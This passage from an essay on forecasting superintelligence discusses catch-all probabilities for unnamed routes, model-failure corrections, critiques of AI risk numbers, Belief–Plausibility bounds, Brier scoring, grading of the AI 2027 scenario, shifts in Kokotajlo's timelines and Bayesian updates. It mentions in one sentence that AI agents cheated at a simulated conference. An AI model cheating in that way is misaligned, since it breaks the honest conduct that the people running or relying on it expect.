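Ruling out the favourite route's named rivals raises the probability of unnamed routes by the same proportion as it raises the favourite's. It is also hard to find evidence against unnamed routes, because we can't derive predictions from a route nobody has described.

Philosophers were arguing about unknown rivals before Stanford. In 1993 Philip Kitcher asked to see a rival explanation before considering whether it threatened our confidence in a theory. Stanford argues that the historical record gives us reason to expect rivals that no one can yet name. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that Stanford gives no evidence that today's theories probably have such rivals, and that the history shows at most that people are bad at noticing rivals when they exist.

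Even if Stanford is right, his argument doesn't tell a forecaster which way to adjust. An unknown rival theory can only lower our confidence in the favourite, but an unlisted route raises the probability of superintelligence and an unlisted obstacle lowers it. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an unnamed route would succeed if all the named ones failed, and a 15% chance that an unnamed obstacle blocks every route. An estimate of 40% from the named routes then becomes

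0.85 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 0.42.

The two corrections almost cancel. Applied to an estimate of 5%, they give 16%, and applied to 90%, they give 78%.

The two figures should probably differ, depending on the deadline. Someone has to discover an unnamed route and then develop it, so it can add very little by 2028, whereas an unnamed obstacle could turn up next month. Some obstacles also appear only once AI is advanced enough to encounter them, as cheating did at Paglieri's simulated conference of agents. By 2100 people would have had decades to find new routes and get around obstacles. Unlisted possibilities therefore count mostly against superintelligence in the next few years, but may well favour it over the century.

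A forecaster could use past technologies to estimate the probability of unnamed routes. Suppose that for 8 of 20 successful technologies, the approach that worked was missing from lists of promising approaches made ten years earlier. Named routes would then account for 60% of successes, so if there is a 30% chance that a named route produces superintelligence first, the total probability is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. But this sample contains only successes, so to estimate unnamed obstacles the forecaster would need a second sample, of technologies that people expected and didn't get. The result also depends on how broad the old lists were, since a list that included "machine learning" would have missed very little of the past decade in AI.

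How hard people have searched for other routes is also evidence of whether any exist. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that a theory's chance of having an unseen rival depends on how the scientific community works and how long the theory has been around. Thousands of AI researchers would profit from finding a better method, so the absence of an obvious one is some evidence that none exists. The evidence is weaker, though, because companies spend most of their money on variations of one young approach.

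It is also unclear how to adjust the catch-all when somebody names a new route. One response is to "shave off" the new route's probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 10% and three new routes take 3% each, only 1% remains. However, three surprises in a row suggest that more are coming, so a forecaster could reasonably raise the catch-all instead. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, avoid choosing a single figure by giving the catch-all a set of probabilities.

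*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* tentatively suggests that people with the same evidence may rationally differ in how optimistic they are about what they haven't thought of. If so, one forecaster can give unlisted routes to superintelligence a probability of 3% and another 20% without either making a mistake. Readers can allow for this difference only if forecasters state that probability separately.

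### When the model is wrong

A forecast can also go wrong because the reasoning behind it is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

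In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Now suppose a model gives superintelligence a 2% chance by some date. A forecaster trusts the model at 80%, and would put the chance at 30% if the model turned out to be wrong. The estimate is

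(0.8 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.076.

Six of those 7.6 percentage points come from outside the model. Months of work that cut the model's figure from 2% to 1% would lower the estimate only to 6.8%, but cutting the outside figure from 30% to 15% would lower it to 4.6%.

Ord and colleagues say the correction matters mainly when the model's figure is extremely low or extremely high. That is true of arguments as reliable as the ones they had in mind. It is less true of forecasts about AI, as we can see by keeping the outside figure at 30% and changing how much the forecaster trusts the model:

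| Model's figure | Trusted at 99.9% | Trusted at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 2.03% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 49.98% | 46% |
| 98% | 97.9% | 84% |

Ord and colleagues suggest judging how far to trust a model by looking separately at its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Calculation errors are common too. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

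A model can still be good enough if its errors are small, as most rounding mistakes are, so the relevant risk is an error large enough to change the answer. AI forecasts have a poor record of avoiding such errors. Cotra's biological anchors report assumed far too little algorithmic progress, and the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that its developers accepted three months later. An 80% chance that a single model of superintelligence is free of such errors may be too high.

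The hardest number to choose is the probability of superintelligence if the model fails. A good starting point is the direct estimate that the forecaster wrote down before seeing the model, adjusted for how the model would most likely fail. If the model gives 2% because it assumes slow progress, its failure probably means that progress is faster. An automatic 50% would be absurd for a deadline next month. Cotra's forecast counted its unassigned 10% as no transformative AI, which in effect set this probability to zero and is hard to justify.

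A second model can make the outside figure matter less. Suppose it also gives 2% and has the same 20% chance of being wrong. If the two fail independently, both are wrong only 4% of the time, and the estimate falls from 7.6% to 3.1%. If the second model is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both are wrong 10% of the time and the estimate is 4.8%. Safety reviewers at the Large Hadron Collider used three lines of argument so that the second would still hold if the first failed, and the third if both did. Models of AI progress that all rely on the same report give much less protection.

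A forecaster should avoid correcting twice for the same thing. If the model already includes unnamed routes and obstacles, the 20% should cover only the other ways it could be wrong.

### Whether any probability has a basis

No model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the figures of 80% and 30% have to be judgements. For some critics this is a reason to distrust the whole exercise. The best-known statement of that view is by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI:

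- **Past cases.** Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of a collision. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.
- **Personal judgement.** In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

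They add that a good track record wouldn't help. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better under a standard scoring rule. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare risks might therefore never be detected.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction, and not all of their argument applies to the arrival of superintelligence. Their objection about past cases does. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people can develop superintelligent AI. This seems too strong, since we can learn something from the history of technology about how often research programmes stall, but that history doesn't support a precise figure. Their doubts about theory also apply. The forecasts they mention, which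 are based on the brain's computing power, have done badly.

The argument about rare events mostly doesn't apply to superintelligence, because few people put its probability by 2040 at one in a million. The number of forecasts needed to test a forecaster falls steeply as the probabilities rise. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, several hundred forecasts would expose someone who never went below 20%. They also accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record. Many steps toward superintelligence are milestones of this kind, but superintelligence itself is a poor one because people disagree about what would count.

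Their conclusion is about public policy, and partly about legitimacy. A government owes people reasons for restricting what they may do, and one forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't much of a reason. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them. A forecast that sets out its steps and evidence might meet this standard, but a survey that only reports the average of many guesses does not.

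The usual reply is that people who have to choose can't avoid relying on probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials. It argues that rough, disputed probabilities are all we have when doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent a $10 billion loss if superintelligence arrives by 2035. If it cares only about expected cost, the spending is worthwhile when the probability of arrival by then is above 10%. A government that declines is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never makes an estimate.

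This reply is right, but the decision shows only which side of 10% the government is acting on. It is no evidence of whether the probability is 15% or 40%, since either would justify spending the money. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that published figures are far more precise than the choice requires.

They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that this is hard to reconcile with their doubts about forecasting. They answer such complaints by putting the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for choosing laws, but it isn't evidence about what will happen. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) declines to quantify probabilities but describes what they see as the median outcome, which is itself a claim about probability.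 *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Anyone deciding how far to rely on the framework therefore needs some view of how likely that is.

They propose that governments choose policies that work across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies might be an example. But this rule excludes any policy that is worthwhile only if superintelligence is fairly likely, such as an expensive programme to prepare for its arrival by 2035. Those policies may matter most if superintelligence is in fact fairly likely.

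### Lower and upper bounds

Another response is to keep the numbers but report ignorance separately from chance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how with a six-sided die. In the example, you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the Belief, which measures how far the evidence supports a star, is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't have one, so as many as four might, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Lohn takes both terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning from incomplete evidence. To get a single probability, Lohn uses only the three sides you have seen. One of them has a star, so the answer is 1/3. This assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. If you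 treated each hidden side as a coin toss instead, you would expect 2.5 stars among the six sides and answer 42%.

The bounds don't depend on either assumption, and the gap between them shows how much there is still to learn. If you turn over a fourth side and it is blank, the bounds become 1/6 and 3/6. If it has a star, they become 2/6 and 4/6. In both cases the gap shrinks from 3/6 to 2/6.

Lohn applies the method to AI catastrophes, but it also works for a list of routes. For each route, a forecaster divides a total of 1 among evidence that it will produce superintelligence by 2040, evidence that it won't, and what they don't know.

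| Route | For | Against | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| New paradigms | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Recursive improvement | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the routes are independent, the lower bound comes from treating everything unknown as failure, and the upper bound from treating it as success:

Lower: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.23

Upper: 1 − (0.50 × 0.45 × 0.40) = 0.91

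Lohn's method for a single probability ignores the unknown part and divides "for" by "for" plus "against". This gives 17%, 10% and 20% for the three routes, or 40% for at least one success. Someone who hears only "40%" can't tell that the evidence would also allow 25% or 85%. (Not knowing how the routes depend on one another would widen the range further.)

A forecaster can add a catch-all row for unnamed routes. If the forecaster knows nothing about them, the row is 0, 0 and 1. The lower bound then stays at 23%, the upper bound rises to 100%, and the formula for a single probability gives no answer because it divides zero by zero. To bring the upper bound below 100%, the forecaster needs some evidence against unnamed routes, such as how long new methods usually take to develop.

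Adding a requirement lowers both bounds. If the table omits the condition that the chip supply keeps growing, the forecaster can add it with 0.6 for, 0.1 against and 0.3 unknown. The lower bound for the three named routes becomes 0.6 × 0.23, or 14%, and the upper bound becomes 0.9 × 0.91, or 82%.

Separating ignorance from evidence can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study whose probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Both could give the evidence for catastrophe a weight of 0.0005. The sceptics would then give the evidence against it a weight of about 0.5, and the worried group would give it only 0.0015, leaving nearly all of its weight on "unknown". The groups would disagree only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this, since nobody asked them. The brief therefore recommends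 asking experts two more questions, one about the strength of the evidence for an outcome and one about the strength of the evidence against it.

Combining experts' estimates this way is much harder. Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%, and each is an independent source of evidence. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent, and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts.

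| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule for conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The experts don't know | No conflict | 32% | 100% |
| It won't happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It won't happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts' agreement that it will happen has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and their agreement that it won't has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Lohn admits that no rule is always right, that some produce paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility can't always be read as bounds on a probability after conflicting sources are combined.

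The main drawback of bounds for a decision-maker is that they may not settle the choice. If preparations are worthwhile above 10%, a range of 14% to 82% is enough to go ahead. If they cost $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold rises to 50%, which lies inside the range, so the government needs another rule. Acting on the upper bound means paying to guard against almost anything nobody has studied, since complete ignorance gives a Plausibility of 100%. Acting on the lower bound means waiting for evidence that may come too late. Acting on the midpoint, 48%, means relying on a single number again, and one chosen with less thought than a direct estimate.

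Bounds are also hard to check. Someone who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, so a track record of wide ranges is little evidence of skill. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that stated probabilities let people see who is consistently accurate. Lohn accepts that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, and says the bounds are meant mainly to explain risks better, not to measure them more accurately. Publishing a probability with the bounds would keep most of that benefit.

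### Scenarios as possibilities

Betz is stricter than Lohn. Betz thinks a scenario describes something that could happen, and that under great uncertainty we often can't legitimately derive probabilities from a set of scenarios. In the climate dispute he would be closer to the IPCC's scenario writers than to Schneider.

He gives the example of a study that collected 162 global energy scenarios and concluded that some renewable sources were "more likely" than others to play an important role. The scenarios were neither a random sample of possible futures nor a complete set of them, so they could not support that conclusion. It would be the same mistake to count five of six methods that date SAR to 2027 and call that an 83% chance. He also objects to using experts' probabilities unless there is reason to think they are good at that specific question. Experts' records on near-term AI progress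 are weak evidence that they are good at forecasting superintelligence.

Betz is just as critical of people who treat a list of known possibilities as complete. In 2001 the IPCC based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models, although everyone involved knew that the models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range covered what the models could show was possible, and readers could easily assume that anything higher was impossible. A model of AI progress that leaves out the possibility of a new paradigm can mislead readers in the same way.

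By Betz's standard, a simulation can establish that an outcome is possible only if all the simulation's assumptions are consistent with what we know. Most complex models fail this standard because they contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* takes the other side in this debate and notes that climate scientists regularly derive probabilities from groups of models, though few philosophers defend the practice.

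Under Betz's approach, the conclusion would probably be that superintelligence by 2040 is possible but not certain. Hardly anyone in the debate disagrees, so this conclusion is not very useful. The approach is more informative about details. For example, a single consistent scenario without a race between governments is enough to refute the claim that superintelligence *must* lead to one, and no probabilities are needed.

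A decision-maker who knows which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are, can't weigh a likely loss against an unlikely one. One common rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the example above, that means preparing, because preparing costs $1 billion whatever happens, while not preparing could cost $10 billion. But the same rule would also justify spending $9.9 billion to prevent that loss, even if the chance of superintelligence by 2035 were one in a million.

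## Checking estimates against what has happened

If a forecaster says only that superintelligence by 2040 is possible but not certain, no outcome can contradict the forecast. We can score a forecast that gives a probability, but only once superintelligence arrives or 2040 ends without it.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

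The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews its 2022 tournament and gives a striking example. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so as yes/no forecasts these score

(1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84.

If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both excellent. A careful forecaster can score badly on a single question, so a fair test needs many questions.

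Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance and says so expects a score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²). Saying 0% raises the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25.

Nobody can yet score a probability of superintelligence by 2040, so for now we can only check nearer predictions by the same person or model. This requires the forecaster to have made some. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but criticizes it for making no intermediate predictions. Redwood Research put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%. To help us choose between forecasters, their nearer predictions also have to differ. If one forecaster gives superintelligence by 2040 a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, but both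 expect the same benchmark scores in 2027, the actual scores won't help us decide whom to believe.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four concerned what AI could do:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
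| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

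The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the simple rules' success partly to the choice of questions, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

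The next large batch of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts will look much better if he has, but if he hasn't, we will learn almost nothing about which group to trust, because both gave that outcome more than a 90% chance.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

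Todd's review covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given pretty good forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
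| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
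| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these only a 7% chance by December 2027. He says he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks as small as a rise from 10% to 12%.

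Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were roughly right about how soon it would change the economy. They correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August, five had a verdict, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

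The two results are compatible because the Ledger selects bold claims and counts a late success as a miss, while Todd mostly looks at the typical forecast on a panel. Five cases is a very small sample, but only one prediction in either collection comes close to being about superintelligence. It predicted AI smarter than any human, and it was wrong.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario with dates and numbers can be checked even if its ending is years away. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their own scenario with events. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

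Dividing the time to an event in the scenario by the actual pace of progress gives a new date for that event. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would happen from about August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After allowing for that, they moved their February dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

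The individual results varied widely:

- **A coding benchmark.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- **OpenAI's money.** Annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the company was worth $500 billion in October 2025, not in June.
- **Time horizons.** These grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.
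- **The speed-up from AI.** This was behind, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed at the time.

The overall figure therefore depends on choices about what to count. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for the same February data, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. By August they had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow coding result, and this may explain some of the later rise.

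Lifland and colleagues found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace. Its predictions for mid-2026 did worse. In the scenario, China brings its AI projects together and puts enormous effort into acquiring chips, which Lifland and colleagues think has not happened.

A pace below 100% doesn't mean the forecast failed. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Matching it exactly would have meant that AI was progressing faster than most of the team expected. But the grades cover only the fairly ordinary years before AI takes over research, so they are good evidence that the writers understood the AI industry and much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

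### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's past forecasts are unusually well documented. The table, which comes mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, gives his median date for AGI, by which he means roughly TED-AI.

| When he gave it | Median date |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
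| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The two oldest dates are rough reconstructions from probabilities he gave for 2040, and the November 2020 date was for a "point of no return". In November 2026, he and his colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts the team's median around the start of 2028. Part of this last change may come from a clearer question, because since August their forecasts have explicitly assumed that nobody slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues admit that they had not been clear about this before.

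Some newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo's forecast moved in 2025 by comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a later median. Even so, his median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. Some of that delay is natural because AGI didn't arrive. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year will always have a median the same number of years away, so it moves one year later each year. The other two and a half years or so must come from a change of mind.

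The main reason Kokotajlo gave in February 2025 for his later date was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He added that the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions. Lifland's median also moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, partly because the team had corrected its model. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both men's dates earlier, after the time horizons METR measures had kept growing fast with new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for these horizons from 5.5 months to 4.

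Other forecasters made similar changes at about the same time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that the first reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025, and that opinion shifted back toward longer ones later that year. He asks whether these shifts were based on evidence or just mood. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives an evidence-based reason for longer timelines, which is that unusually fast progress had seemed quite possible for 2025 and hadn't happened.

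One way to test whether such changes are reasonable is to check whether they move in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next year should give it now. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times in a row between 2018 and 2022. That suggests he was reacting too little to each piece of evidence, though a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern.

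The other test is whether the estimate swings too much. Suppose a forecaster keeps updating the probability of a yes/no event until the answer is known. If they respond correctly to evidence, the squares of their changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. From 50% that is 0.25, which allows 25 changes of ten points (0.1² each) but fewer than three of 30 points. One forecaster could exceed that total by bad luck, but a large group that kept exceeding it would be reacting to noise. The formula doesn't work for median dates, so forecasters who want others to check their judgement should also publish the probability for a fixed date with each update.

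Kokotajlo's reversal looks like a reasonable response to changing evidence. AI progress in 2025 seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, but in early 2026 AI agents improved at coding faster than he had expected.

People disagree more about the November changes. Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly and calls their changes "suspiciously asymmetric". Each could be right about a different group of forecasters.

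### From benchmarks to superintelligence

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. If accuracy on near-term questions carried over to distant ones, the best short-run forecasters should have tended toward similar long-run views. This is a weak test for superintelligence, because most of the 38 short-run questions had nothing to do with AI and the long-run questions were about catastrophes. Still, the result gives no support for settling the question by deferring to the forecasters with the best records.

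Success at one kind of software task doesn't even carry over reliably to another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Redwood Research had expected it to be about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's.

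Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, while superintelligence also requires excellence at tasks that aren't. Someone who correctly predicted the FrontierMath scores has therefore shown, at most, a good understanding of AI progress on easily checked tasks. The record is more useful for rebutting particular arguments. For example, a forecaster who gave superintelligence a low probability because they expected AI to take decades to solve famous mathematical problems was wrong about that, and should now give a higher probability or a different reason.

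### Routes against trend lines

No estimate built from a list of routes has yet been shown to be more accurate than simple trend extrapolation. Most can't be compared, because they give no probabilities or, like the ten-step estimate from 2023, have a deadline that is still far off.

Cotra's biological anchors can be partly checked, because they relied on separate forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms. A retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, where she extended well-measured trends. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, which spoiled the overall result. She had extended a badly measured trend, relying mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task.

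The AI Futures Model hasn't clearly beaten a trend line either, since it didn't predict the speed-up its developers accepted in November. Judging the model by its developers' current opinions is also risky. In August, Lifland was glad that his 2025 median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 date given by the model of the time. Three months later he expected SAR in 2027, which makes the old model's date look better than his own. Neither date has arrived, so the comparison changed only because his expectations did.

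Trend extrapolation is difficult too, because forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. Extending the fast progress since 2024 would have beaten most of the forecasters Todd reviewed, but extending the average of the previous five years would probably have done badly. To choose between them in early 2025, a forecaster had to judge whether reasoning models had caused a lasting change. Thinking about routes to superintelligence can help with that judgment, even if multiplying and adding their probabilities doesn't produce a better forecast than extending a trend.

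### Updating on new evidence

Whatever method produced an estimate, Bayes' rule tells the forecaster how to change it. For a claim H and an observation E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

How strongly an observation supports a claim depends on how much more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. All numbers in the following example are invented.

A forecaster considers superintelligence by 2040 and thinks there is a 70% chance that the supply of chips keeps growing, which every route needs. If it does, AI-run research has a 40% chance of producing superintelligence, and a new paradigm discovered by people has a 25% chance. The two are independent, so the estimate is

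0.7 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) = 0.385.

**An observation that favours one route.** In 2028 an AI working alone invents a training technique as good as the best human one. The forecaster had given this a 60% chance if AI-run research would succeed, and 20% if it wouldn't. The probability for that route becomes

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.67,

and the overall estimate rises to 0.7 × (1 − 0.33 × 0.75), or 52.5%. The route has gained 27 points but the total only 14, because the other route might have succeeded anyway and both still need chips.

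If no AI had managed this by the end of 2028, the forecaster should have lowered the estimate for the route to 25% and the total to 30.6%. The invention had a 36% chance at the start, so the average of the two possible later totals, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.36 × 52.5% + 0.64 × 30.6% = 38.5%, the same as the original total. A forecaster who plans to raise the estimate if the invention appears, but not to lower it otherwise, breaks the rule that this average must equal the original estimate.

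**An observation about the shared condition.** The largest chipmaker then postpones its new factories by several years. This had a 30% chance if the chip supply would keep growing and a 70% chance if it wouldn't. The probability of enough chips falls to

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5,

and the estimate falls to 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The news hasn't changed what either route could do with enough chips, but no further success on either of them can now lift the total above 50% unless the outlook for chips improves.

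**An observation that lowers the whole estimate.** By 2032 the best models of every company have stopped improving for two years. The forecaster thinks such a stall has a 10% chance if superintelligence is coming by 2040 and a 40% chance if it isn't. The new estimate is

(0.375 × 0.1) / (0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.4) = 0.13.

These last two probabilities must reflect what the forecaster already knows. The postponed factories make a stall more likely whether or not superintelligence is coming, so the 10% may be too low. If the right figures are 20% and 40%, the estimate falls only to 23%.
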